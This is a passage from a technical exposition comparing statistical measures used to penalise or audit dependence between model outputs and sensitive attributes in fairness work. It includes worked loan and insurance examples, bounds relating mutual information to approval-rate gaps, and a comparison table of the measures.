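Now let the output be a score while the attribute still has two values. The distance between two scores is the width of the range of cut-offs that would separate them. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, lead to different decisions at any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.8, a range of 0.2. Distance covariance for scores is therefore the sum, over all cut-offs u, of the distance covariance for the resulting yes-or-no decisions. At each cut-off that is 4 Cov², and the covariance is π(1 − π) times the rate gap Δ(u), apart from its sign. So

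dCov²(Ŷ, S) = 4π²(1 − π)² ∫ Δ(u)² du.

For the four applicants, the gaps are:

| Cut-off between | Approved, S = 0 | Approved, S = 1 | Squared gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 |

The integral is 0.3. Half the applicants have S = 1, so the factor in front is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the result is again 0.075.

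The formula gives distance covariance a concrete meaning for a lender that has not yet chosen a cut-off, since it summarises the squared rate gaps at every possible cut-off. It also shows that distance covariance depends strongly on group size, a weakness shared by mutual information. If group B in the loan example fell from 30% to 1% of applicants while approval rates stayed the same, the squared distance covariance would fall to about 1/450 of its value, and the distance correlation would fall from 0.185 to 0.04.

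The integral is half the energy distance between the two groups' scores. Energy distance compares two distributions by taking twice the average distance between a member of one and a member of the other, and subtracting the average distance within each. The applicants' scores differ by 0.4 on average between groups and by 0.1 within each group, counting each person's zero distance to themselves. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. In general,

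dCov²(Ŷ, S) = 2π²(1 − π)² × energy distance,

and this holds for vectors as well as single scores. Székely and Rizzo (2013) treat distance correlation as one member of a wider family of "energy" statistics, all computed from distances between observations.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, use this link to prove that when a later model uses a representation, the difference between the two groups' average outputs is at most M/(2π(1 − π)) times the distance covariance between the representation and the attribute. M measures the later model's complexity and is larger if small changes in the representation can change the output sharply. A strict cut-off is an extreme case, so the bound needs an extra term for yes-or-no decisions.

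### Why its supporters prefer it

Three groups of researchers have argued for distance covariance over other measures. Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed it as an alternative to mutual information in their FairDisCo method. *Bridging Fairness Gaps* (Huang and Liu, 2024) uses it for demographic parity and a conditional version for equalized odds. In September 2025, Lee and colleagues introduced a version for several attributes of different types.

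Huang and Liu argue mainly that distance correlation is easier to estimate. Computing mutual information for a continuous score or a long vector generally requires the probability density of the outputs or some substitute for it. Huang and Liu object that the usual substitutes are upper or lower bounds that assume normal distributions, an assumption that may be wrong. They object similarly to maximal correlation, which is the largest correlation obtainable by transforming both variables, because no program can search every transformation. Distance correlation needs only the distances between people in the sample, so its estimation error comes from the sample alone and shrinks as the sample grows.

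This argument is weak for outputs with a few classes, because an analyst can calculate the probabilities for mutual information directly from a table of counts. Distance covariance can also require distributional assumptions. According to Huang and Liu, FairDisCo used the population formula and had to assume normal distributions to compute it.

The sample formula is also convenient for training. It is a closed expression made of sums and distances that you can differentiate wherever no two outputs are identical. Shi and colleagues note that it needs neither a second network trained to predict the attribute nor a kernel bandwidth, the smoothing width that many other measures require. Székely and Rizzo add that it needs no matrix inversion and works for any sample of two or more, even if the vectors have more entries than the sample has people. However, the number of distances grows with the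 square of the sample size, so 10,000 people require tables with 100 million entries each.

Lee and colleagues put more emphasis on the range of attributes the measure can handle. A developer can enter age in years instead of sorting people into bands. This works because of the cut-off argument. For a score and an age, squared distance covariance is four times the integral, over all score cut-offs u and all age cut-offs v, of the squared covariance between "score is above u" and "age is above v". It therefore covers every way of dividing people into younger and older. Suppose equal numbers of drivers are 20, 40 and 60 years old, and an insurer charges the 20- and 60-year-olds a high premium and the 40-year-olds a low one. The Pearson correlation between age and premium is zero, but the distance correlation is 0.56. Bands can still be necessary for other steps. Lee and colleagues trained on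 continuous age but grouped it into three bands when they compared the distributions of predictions.

Supporters also value distance correlation's fixed range from 0 to 1, which mutual information lacks unless one chooses an entropy to divide it by. Most of the fairness penalties, however, use the unscaled distance covariance, which does not have this range. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) gives a more practical reason for using the unscaled version. It plots the violation of demographic parity against distance covariance in one example and concludes from the relationship that distance covariance is a suitable constraint.

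Distance correlation has a smaller advantage over mutual information for equalized odds. If the true outcome is categorical, an analyst can compute distance covariance within each outcome class and combine the results, as Shi and colleagues do. They weight each class by the fourth power of its share because their estimator samples people in groups of four. If 10% of borrowers default, the defaulters receive about 0.015% of the total weight. The combined measure is still zero only if both classes satisfy independence, but unequal treatment of defaulters barely changes it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak for rare classes. The conditional version that Huang and Liu use also has fourth-power weights, and it requires a kernel bandwidth for the outcome, which the basic formula does not need.

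### Encoding categories and choosing units

Calculating distances between people requires numbers, so categories such as ethnicity or region must first be converted. Lee and colleagues use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for people in that category and a 0 for everyone else. Any two different categories are then √2 apart. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 instead would put the first and third twice as far apart as the first and second, implying an order that usually doesn't exist.

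The choice affects the result. In an earlier example, group A made up half the applicants and groups B and C a quarter each, and the lender approved 60% of A and 40% of each of the others. The distance correlation between decision and group depends on the encoding:

| Encoding | Distance correlation |
|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.18 |
| A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 | 0.19 |
| B = 1, A = 2, C = 3 | 0.13 |
| B and C merged into one group | 0.20 |

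When you merge B and C (last row), distance correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.20, while mutual information stays the same.

Distance correlation is still zero only under independence for any encoding that gives each group a distinct value. An analyst could also choose distances that reflect how similar two categories are, but not every choice preserves this guarantee. Lyons (2013), in *Distance Covariance in Metric Spaces*, proved that it holds exactly when the distances satisfy a geometric condition called strong negative type. Straight-line distances between vectors satisfy this condition, so one-hot encoding preserves the guarantee.

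Distance covariance also depends on the units of measurement. Székely and Rizzo show that multiplying a variable by a constant multiplies the squared distance covariance by the constant's absolute value. If a lender reports scores from 300 to 850 instead of 0 to 1, the squared distance covariance becomes 550 times as large. This is why Lee and colleagues advise developers to choose a new range of penalty weights λ for each dataset. Distance correlation doesn't change with the units, but it also doesn't reflect how large the differences in scores are. If everyone in one of two equally large groups scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the distance correlation is 1, as it would be for scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The squared distance covariance is 0.0025 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

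Nonlinear changes of scale affect even the distance correlation. Suppose the four applicants pay premiums of 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 euros instead of receiving scores. The distance correlation with S is 0.86 for the premiums and 0.91 for their logarithms, while the mutual information would be the same for both.

With several attributes, the units also determine how much each one counts. Lee and colleagues combine each person's attributes into one vector and compute distances between the vectors. If sex is 0 or 1 and age is in years, a man and a woman 30 years apart in age are √(30² + 1²) = 30.02 apart, so sex hardly contributes. With age in decades, the distance is 3.16, and sex counts for more. Székely and colleagues describe a version that first rescales each vector by its covariance matrix, which removes the influence of the units. The covariance matrix must be invertible, so a developer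 who uses one-hot columns must drop one column per attribute.

Measuring dependence on several attributes together reveals fairness gerrymandering. For a classifier that favours only Black men and white women, the distance correlation is zero for sex alone and for race alone. It is 0.53 for the two attributes together when each is a 0-or-1 column, and 0.76 when the four combinations are one-hot encoded. The second value is higher because one-hot encoding puts Black men no further from white women, who get the same outcome, than from Black women, who do not.

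## The case for other measures of dependence and for plain differences in rates

For the classifier that favours only Black men and white women, distance correlation is 0.53 or 0.76, depending on how the analyst encodes race and sex. Mutual information doesn't depend on the encoding, but it is hard to compute for continuous outputs. Some researchers therefore prefer another measure of dependence, while others would rather report the difference in rates, which is easy to understand.

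### Maximal correlation

Maximal correlation is the highest Pearson correlation one can reach by transforming both variables:

HGR(Ŷ, S) = sup ρ(f(Ŷ), g(S)).

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, and the supremum (least upper bound) is over all functions f and g with finite, nonzero variance. The initials stand for Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, who developed the idea between 1935 and 1959. The value is 0 only if the output and the attribute are independent, and it is 1 if some such function of the output always equals some such function of the attribute.

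It is therefore 1 for the gerrymandered classifier under any encoding that keeps the four groups distinct. It is also 1 for the insurer that charges 20- and 60-year-olds a high premium and 40-year-olds a low one, because whether a customer is 40 determines the premium. In that example, the distance correlation was 0.56 and the Pearson correlation was 0.

*Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) proposed maximal correlation so that developers could handle attributes such as age or financial status without cutting them into bands. *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2020) also cites the measure's fixed range as an advantage, and applies it to a model's errors, Ŷ − Y, as well as to its outputs. In car insurance, demographic parity would make older drivers pay more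 than they cost to insure and younger drivers less. Requiring only that the errors be independent of age lets premiums follow the costs.

The calculation is exact when both variables are categorical. *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues, 2019) uses a 1975 theorem, by which the result is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries P(ŷ, s)/√(P(ŷ)P(s)). (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions.) In the loan example this value is 0.185, the same as the absolute Pearson correlation, because transforming a two-valued variable can only shift and rescale it.

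Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, cite a result that, when dependence is weak, mutual information is approximately half the sum of the squares of all the singular values after the first. In the loan example that is 0.185²/2 = 0.0171 nats, close to the exact 0.0175. They object that the usual definition of maximal correlation keeps only the largest of these values, and they penalise several at once.

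Maximal correlation captures only the strongest link between output and attribute, which can be an advantage when a group is small. Suppose a lender gives a special code to every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and to nobody else. The maximal correlation is 1, however the lender treats everyone else. If the output reveals only whether an applicant belongs to that group, the mutual information is just 0.056 nats.

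### Why maximal correlation is hard to estimate

With continuous variables, searching too many functions f and g makes the sample value misleading. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, point out that if everyone in a sample has a different age, some function of age matches the outputs exactly. The sample value is then 1 even if age and output are unrelated. Every practical estimator therefore restricts the functions, and the result depends on the restriction.

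Mary and colleagues estimate the probability densities by kernel smoothing and penalise an upper bound on the maximal correlation. Grari and colleagues object that Gaussian smoothing is a strong assumption that won't suit every dataset, so they train two neural networks to find f and g instead. In tests on four patterns of data with 500 points each, their estimate was always the highest. They inferred that it was the closest to the true value, because searching a limited set of functions cannot give a correlation above the true maximum.

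That reasoning is valid for a whole population but not for a sample, where flexible functions can fit the noise. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, tested the estimators on patterns for which they knew the best transformations. On noisy points around a circle, the neural estimate was too high, and the correlation fell when they applied the learned functions to new data. The neural estimate also varied widely across 30 random seeds. The density-based estimate was often too low, although in theory it comes from an upper bound.

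Their own estimator restricts f and g to polynomials. It gives the same result on every run, and on three benchmark datasets a degree of about 3 captured nearly all the correlation found with higher degrees. However, the estimator underestimated the correlation in a rapidly oscillating pattern, and it doesn't remove the sampling problem. On the Communities and Crime data, they limited the correlation between predicted violent crime and the share of white residents to 0.3. The training data met the limit, but on held-out data the correlation was 0.37 with their penalty and 0.46 with the neural penalty. The share of variance explained on held-out data fell from 0.52 to about 0.27. On the larger Adult dataset, with age as the attribute, a limit of 0.2 also held on new data and reduced accuracy only slightly.

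### The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) has the same form as squared distance covariance but uses similarities between people instead of distances:

HSIC(Ŷ, S) = E[k(Ŷ, Ŷ′) l(S, S′)] + E[k(Ŷ, Ŷ′)] E[l(S, S′)] − 2E[k(Ŷ, Ŷ′) l(S, S″)].

The functions k and l are kernels, which measure how similar any two people are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

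Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that distance covariance is one instance of this criterion. Choose a kernel for which

|x − x′| = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′),

and do the same for S. If you substitute these expressions into the formula for distance covariance, every term that involves only one person cancels. What remains is the product of the two −2k terms, so

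dCov²(Ŷ, S) = 4 HSIC(Ŷ, S).

One such kernel for scores above zero is the smaller of the two scores. With this kernel, the four applicants from the earlier calculation have an HSIC of 0.01875, a quarter of their squared distance covariance of 0.075.

The theorem also holds in reverse, since every kernel that distinguishes all values defines a kind of squared distance. Choosing between HSIC and distance covariance therefore only means choosing a kernel. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that kernels other than the standard distance can give more sensitive tests of independence, and noted that kernels exist for text strings and graphs. HSIC with a bounded kernel, such as the Gaussian, also doesn't require finite means.

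The cost of this freedom is that someone has to choose. Take the earlier example in which everyone in group A scores 0.5 and the equally large group B splits between 0.2 and 0.8. Rescaling HSIC with a Gaussian kernel in the way that distance correlation rescales distance covariance gives:

| Bandwidth σ | Normalised HSIC |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

A very wide bandwidth makes the Gaussian kernel almost linear, and the criterion then approaches ordinary covariance, which is zero here. Distance correlation needs no bandwidth and is 0.67.

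In *Fair Kernel Learning*, Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017) chose HSIC as a penalty because it handles several sensitive attributes at once and gives a regression problem with an exact solution. To get that solution, they leave the predictions untransformed, even in the version that applies a kernel to S. Their penalty can therefore detect changes in the average prediction with S, but not a difference in spread between two groups with the same average.

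Baharlouei and colleagues object that HSIC can be zero under strong dependence and has no fixed range. The first objection is correct for linear kernels but not for the Gaussian kernel. The second is easy to fix by normalising HSIC, as in the table.

### The Cramér–von Mises coefficient

Gimó, Vladimirova and colleagues (2025), in *Independence-based Fairness via CvM Regularization*, penalise the Cramér–von Mises coefficient, which starts from the decisions that a score would produce. For a cut-off t, compare the variance between groups' approval rates with the total variance of the decisions, and average each over cut-offs placed at the scores of randomly drawn people:

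ξ(S, Ŷ) = ∫ Var(P(Ŷ ≥ t | S)) dF(t) / ∫ Var(1{Ŷ ≥ t}) dF(t).

F is the distribution of scores, and 1{Ŷ ≥ t} is 1 for people who reach the cut-off t and 0 for others. The coefficient is 0 only if the score and the attribute are independent, and 1 if the attribute determines the score. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses a related index and also describes it as an average over all cut-offs.

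With two groups, the variance between their approval rates is π(1 − π)Δ(t)², where π is one group's share of the population. The coefficient therefore summarises the same squared rate gaps as distance covariance, but with different weights. Distance covariance weights a range of cut-offs by its width, while the coefficient weights it by how many people have scores there, so the coefficient depends only on the order of the scores. If the four applicants' premiums change to 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 euros, their coefficient stays at 0.6, while their distance correlation changes from 0.91 to 0.86.

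Like mutual information and distance correlation, the coefficient doesn't reflect how large the differences in scores are. It also requires ordered outputs, so it doesn't directly apply to texts or vectors of probabilities. Gimó and colleagues report that penalising it reduced violations of demographic parity on small and large tabular datasets.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence

The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence compares two groups' output distributions, p and q:

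D(p, q) = −log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)].

The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. For the lender's approval rates of 50% and 30%, it is −log(0.25/0.29) = 0.148. Unlike mutual information and distance correlation, it doesn't fall when one group is small, because its formula doesn't use group sizes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed it as a penalty in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (December 2025). They report better demographic parity and equal opportunity, with competitive accuracy, on four tabular datasets and one image dataset. *Fairness via Independence*, an ICLR 2026 paper, has the same five authors, method and number of datasets, so it is almost certainly the same work under a new title.

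Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They prove that for normal distributions their divergence is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and conclude that it offers the same control over group differences while being tighter. But if one quantity is never larger than another, reducing the smaller one doesn't limit the larger one. The inequality also fails for yes-or-no decisions. In the loan example, their divergence is 0.148, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups is only 0.087 in one direction and 0.082 in the other.

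For continuous scores, the estimator needs kernel smoothing, which requires choosing a bandwidth. The definition also requires separate groups, so a developer must divide a continuous attribute such as age into bands.

### Rate gaps and ratios

The simplest alternative is to report each group's approval rate. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) calls demographic parity possibly the most popular fairness metric and measures departures from it by the difference in rates. For the lender, the difference is 20 percentage points, so group B gets 20 fewer loans per 100 applicants than group A. A mutual information of 0.0175 nats doesn't show how large the difference is or which group is worse off. The difference in rates also doesn't change when a group's share of the population shrinks.

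Regulators often use a ratio instead. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compares selection rates this way, as Lee, Bu and colleagues note, and generally treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact in hiring. The lender's ratio is 30/50 = 0.6. The same gap can correspond to different ratios. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by one point, as do rates of 50% and 49%, but the ratios are 0.5 and 0.98.

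A rate gap is hard to use as a penalty in gradient-based training because a slight change in a score usually changes no decision, so the gap usually has a gradient of zero. Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, solve this by replacing each score with a narrow normal distribution centred on it and counting the part above the cut-off as a fraction of an approval. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.1, a score of 0.55 counts as 0.69 approvals and a score of 0.45 as 0.31. Their penalty adds up the absolute differences between each group's smoothed approval rate and the overall rate. Without smoothing, the penalty in the loan example is |0.50 − 0.44| + |0.30 − 0.44| = 0.20, which equals the rate gap.

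The bandwidth matters little here because the method needs only one probability for each group, not the whole distribution. In a test with 10,000 draws and a true probability of 0.5, Cho and colleagues estimated 0.5055, 0.5083 and 0.5091 with bandwidths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. On the COMPAS and Adult data, their penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than a covariance penalty or an adversarial network.

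### What rate gaps miss

Groups can have equal approval rates at one cut-off and unequal rates at another. A developer who doesn't control the cut-off therefore needs to limit the gaps at every cut-off. Distance covariance and the Cramér–von Mises coefficient summarise these gaps.

Measuring a difference in rates across a continuous attribute such as age requires splitting it into bands, which can hide dependence. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of drivers aged 20, 40, 60 and 80, and charges a high premium only to those aged 20 and 80. If the analyst splits the drivers at age 50, half of each band pays the high premium, so the difference in rates is zero.

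Giuliani and colleagues offer a version of the gap that needs no bands. Its simplest form is |Cov(S, Ŷ)/Var(S)|, the absolute slope of a straight line fitted to outputs against the attribute. With two groups coded 0 and 1, this equals the rate gap, and for age it could be euros of premium per year of age. A straight line would also miss the insurer's pattern, but the measure allows curves, so an analyst could add the square of age. It deliberately covers only average outputs, so a value of zero doesn't establish independence. They argue that a difference in spread may have an innocent cause, and that an analyst may want to measure the averages alone.

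Comparing rates across many groups requires a way to combine the gaps between them. Ten yes-or-no attributes form 1,024 groups, which make 523,776 pairs. The largest gap will often come from a tiny group, because small groups' rates vary more by chance. If a group has ten members and a true approval rate of 50%, its observed rate will be off by 30 points or more about 11% of the time. Adding up the differences, as Cho and colleagues do, gives a group of ten the same weight as a group of 10,000. Mutual information weights groups by size, so even a large gap may barely change it if the group affected is small.

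### The measures compared

| Measure | Zero only under independence | Bounded | Continuous attributes | Density estimation | Cost in sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Yes | Only if normalised | Yes | For continuous outputs, or a substitute | Low for a few classes, high for long vectors |
| Distance correlation | Yes | 0 to 1 | Yes | No | Moderate; biased upwards in small samples |
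| Maximal correlation | Yes | 0 to 1 | Yes | In some estimators | Low for a few classes, high with flexible functions |
| HSIC | With a suitable kernel | 0 to 1 if normalised | Yes | No, but often a bandwidth | Moderate; depends on the kernel |
| Cramér–von Mises coefficient | Yes | 0 to 1 | Yes | No | Low for one score and a few groups |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence | Yes | No | Only in bands | For continuous outputs | Grows with the number of groups and the length of the output |
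| Rate gap | Only for yes-or-no decisions | 0 to 1 | Only in bands | No, except to smooth a penalty | Low for large groups, high for many small ones |

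## What a given value says about how groups are treated

In the loan example, a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates corresponds to a mutual information of 0.0175 nats and a distance correlation of 0.185. An analyst needs to know the group sizes to convert these numbers back into statements about approval rates.

### From mutual information to a rate gap

Pinsker's inequality applies to any event, such as a score above 0.6. If the event's probability differs by d between two distributions P and Q, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is at least 2d² nats.

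Let group B make up a share π of the population, and let Δ be the gap between the two groups' approval rates. The overall approval rate lies between them, πΔ away from group A's rate and (1 − π)Δ away from group B's. Mutual information is the average of the groups' divergences from the whole population, weighted by their shares, so

I(Ŷ; S) ≥ (1 − π) × 2(πΔ)² + π × 2((1 − π)Δ)² = 2π(1 − π)Δ².

Solving for the gap gives

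Δ ≤ √(I / (2π(1 − π))).

In the loan example the limit is √(0.0175/0.42) = 0.204, and the true gap is 0.20.

Pinsker's inequality holds for every event, so the limit applies at every cut-off and to any other decision rule that uses only the score. The limit is most useful before anyone has chosen a cut-off, because an analyst who already has the decisions can count each group's approvals directly.

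The same formula gives the highest mutual information that still guarantees a chosen limit on the gap:

| Smaller group's share | Guarantees at most 5 points | Guarantees at most 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00125 nats | 0.0200 nats |
| 30% | 0.00105 nats | 0.0168 nats |
| 10% | 0.00045 nats | 0.0072 nats |
| 1% | 0.00005 nats | 0.0008 nats |

A mutual information of 0.02 guarantees a gap of at most 20 points between two equally large groups, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on the gap if one group makes up 1% of the population.

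The limit is close to the true gap in the loan example, but it can be useless when dependence is strong. In the earlier example, everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of the equally large group B scores 0.2 and the other half scores 0.8. Mutual information is 0.693 nats, which gives a limit of 1.18, although no gap can exceed 1. The actual gap is 0.5 at any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8, except 0.5.

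In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for any decision that a later user makes from a representation alone. Their proof limits the rate gap to the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' distributions. This sum counts the difference between the groups twice, once where group A is more common and once where group B is, so the rate gap for a yes-or-no decision can be at most half of it. Their theorem is correct but about twice as loose as necessary, giving 0.41 instead of 0.204 for the loan example.

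Gupta and colleagues also give a version for more than two groups, which depends on the share of the smallest group. If that share is 1%, the version limits the gap to less than 100 points only when mutual information is below 0.00005 nats. Applying Pinsker's inequality to two particular groups, with shares πᵢ and πⱼ, gives a much better limit:

Δ ≤ √(I(πᵢ + πⱼ) / (2πᵢπⱼ)).

For groups with shares of 50% and 1%, this falls below 100 points once mutual information is under about 0.02 nats.

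According to Gupta and colleagues, earlier researchers often justified limiting mutual information by the data-processing inequality and by the intuition that mutual information and the rate gap both measure dependence. In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019) offered a cap on mutual information as a fairness limit that non-experts could interpret. In support, they showed that mutual information and the rate gap tended to rise together across the representations they trained. This pattern is a reason to expect a lower cap to help, but it doesn't establish how large a gap a given cap allows. In one experiment they used a cap of 0.1 nats, which would allow approval rates of about 72% and 28% for two equally large groups.

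### What distance covariance limits

For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, the gap Δ can be calculated exactly from the distance covariance, which equals 2π(1 − π)Δ. In the loan example, the gap is 0.084/0.42 = 0.20.

For scores, squared distance covariance is 4π²(1 − π)² times the integral of the squared rate gaps over all cut-offs, as derived earlier. If scores run from 0 to 1, dividing distance covariance by 2π(1 − π) therefore gives the root-mean-square gap over all cut-offs. The gap at a particular cut-off can be much larger. In the earlier example, there are two equally large groups, and everyone in one scores 0.50 while everyone in the other scores 0.51. The squared distance covariance is 0.0025, so the root-mean-square gap is 0.05/0.5 = 10 percentage points. At a cut-off of 0.505, however, the gap is 100 percentage points, because the lender approves everyone in the higher-scoring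 group and no one else.

A developer might accept an average if they know the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) defines disparity as the expected rate gap at a cut-off drawn uniformly at random. This measure doesn't square the gaps, so in this example it gives 1 point instead of 10. Neither average protects applicants if the lender later picks 0.505.

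### Scores that barely differ

The example with equal averages shows how differently the measures treat the size of a difference. Suppose group B's scores move from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.49 and 0.51, while everyone in group A still scores 0.5:

| | B scores 0.2 or 0.8 | B scores 0.49 or 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Distance correlation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Squared distance covariance | 0.0375 | 0.00125 |

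Mutual information stays the same because the score still reveals the group. Distance correlation stays the same because the change divides every distance between scores by 30, and the measure's normalization cancels that factor. Squared distance covariance falls by the same factor.

If the scores are prices, squared distance covariance responds correctly to the change. Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 euros times the score. Before the change, half of group B pays 300 euros less than group A and the other half pays 300 euros more. Afterwards, the differences are only 10 euros, and few customers would say the treatment is as unequal as before. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is easier to interpret in this case. It is how far premiums would have to move for the two groups' distributions to match, which is 300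 euros before the change and 10 euros after.

If a lender approves applicants who score above a fixed cut-off, the effect of the change on the gap in approval rates depends on the cut-off. At 0.6, the lender originally approves half of group B and nobody in group A. After the change it approves nobody, so the gap disappears. At 0.505, the gap is 50 percentage points both before and after. A lender that instead approves the top-scoring quarter of applicants makes the same decisions before and after, and every loan goes to group B. When only the ranking matters, mutual information and distance correlation correctly stay the same.

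Even then, mutual information can depend on details unrelated to fairness. If the lender rounded the scores to one decimal place, everyone would score 0.5 after the change, and mutual information would drop from 1 bit to zero.

### Small groups

Both measures give little weight to small groups. Here the lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B throughout, and only group B's share of applicants changes:

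| Group B's share | Mutual information (nats) | Distance correlation | Limit on the gap from mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0175 | 0.185 | 20.4 points |
| 10% | 0.0074 | 0.120 | 20.3 points |
| 1% | 0.0008 | 0.040 | 20.3 points |

The last column hardly changes because the formula divides by 2π(1 − π), which removes most of the effect of group size. Readers cannot make this correction if an auditor publishes mutual information without the group shares. For example, 0.0175 nats corresponds to a 20-point gap in the original loan example. If one group made up 1% of applicants, the same value could come from a lender that approves everyone in that group and 17% of everyone else, a gap of 83 points.

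Some measures based on rate gaps have the same weakness. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) looks at the subgroup measure that Kearns and colleagues introduced, which multiplies a group's gap from the overall approval rate by the group's share of the population. The product equals the difference between the share of all applicants who are both in the group and approved and the share expected under independence. For group B, it falls from 0.042 to 0.002 when the group shrinks from 30% to 1% of applicants.

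One defense of this weighting is that it reflects the number of people affected. Among 10,000 applicants, raising group B's approval rate to match group A's would mean 600 more loans if B makes up 30% of the applicants, and 20 more if it makes up 1%. But a member of group B has the same 30% chance of a loan in either case, and complaints of discrimination are usually about that chance. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects to metrics that "lower the fairness bar" for smaller groups to make estimation easier. It proposes testing whether every group is likely to receive some minimum level of performance.

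### No common threshold

*Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) calls exact independence nearly always impossible when a model must also be useful, so someone has to decide how much dependence to tolerate. No generally accepted threshold exists for mutual information or distance correlation, and the thresholds people use for approval rates don't translate into one.

The table applies the US four-fifths guideline, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, to three pairs of selection rates, with group B at 30% of applicants:

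| Selection rates, A and B | Gap | Ratio | Mutual information (nats) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 20 points | 0.60 | 0.0175 | 0.18 |
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 0.80 | 0.0042 | 0.09 |
| 3% and 1% | 2 points | 0.33 | 0.0021 | 0.06 |

The loan example would clearly fail the guideline, even though its mutual information of 0.0175 nats is only 3% of the uncertainty about group membership. No cut-off on either measure could reproduce the guideline, because the third pair of rates fails badly but has lower values on both measures than the second pair, which passes.

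Conventions for rates also conflict. Monnier and colleagues report in the MIFair paper that practitioners often accept gaps of up to 20 points, a standard the loan example narrowly meets.

Values from different datasets are hard to compare even without a threshold. Mutual information depends on the sizes of the groups and on the overall approval rate, and distance covariance also depends on the units of the output. Lee and colleagues therefore train with a distance covariance penalty but set its strength using the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence between the subgroups' predictions, which is equal to mutual information. They still call the level they chose for COMPAS arbitrary. They also reject significance tests for this purpose because a large enough sample makes even a trivial dependence significant.

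Their COMPAS results show why they wanted a second measure. With a moderate penalty, distance covariance fell 94%, from 0.0133 to 0.0008, but the share of the variance in predictions that came from differences between subgroup averages fell only from 0.34 to 0.22.

Comparing fairness notions within one dataset raises the same problem. Suppose the lender approved 80% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 60% of those in group B. This 20-point violation of equal opportunity has a mutual information of 0.0147 nats, while the 20-point violation of demographic parity in the original example has 0.0175. The values differ because group B makes up 18% of the applicants who would repay but 30% of all applicants, and because the approval rates are higher than in the original example. Dividing by an entropy makes such values easier to compare, but only partly corrects for group size.

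### Combining many groups into one score

With more than two groups, a single number also has to summarise several gaps. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) calls the rule for summarising them a meta-metric. Common choices include the largest gap between any two groups, the sum of all gaps and the share of gaps above some tolerance. The paper treats mutual information as another meta-metric, which combines the groups' results without first calculating gaps between them.

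These rules can give conflicting results even in simple cases. The table below, modelled on an example in their paper, shows four groups of equal size whose approval rates always range from 10% to 90%. For distance correlation, the groups are one-hot encoded.

| Approval rates | Largest gap | Mutual information (nats) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 37%, 63%, 90% | 80 points | 0.20 | 0.45 |
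| 10%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 80 points | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 80 points | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The largest gap is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish one isolated group from a population split in half. Mutual information and distance correlation are both higher for the split, which implies that it is worse. Someone who cares most about a single group being left far behind the others might disagree.

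Monnier and colleagues then tested the rules on seven standard classifiers trained on the Adult data, comparing true positive rates across ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Every classifier was the fairest under at least one rule. A support vector machine was the fairest according to mutual information and the largest gap, but the most biased according to every rule that counted gaps above a tolerance. Some of these subgroups are small, so chance probably explains part of the disagreement between the rules.

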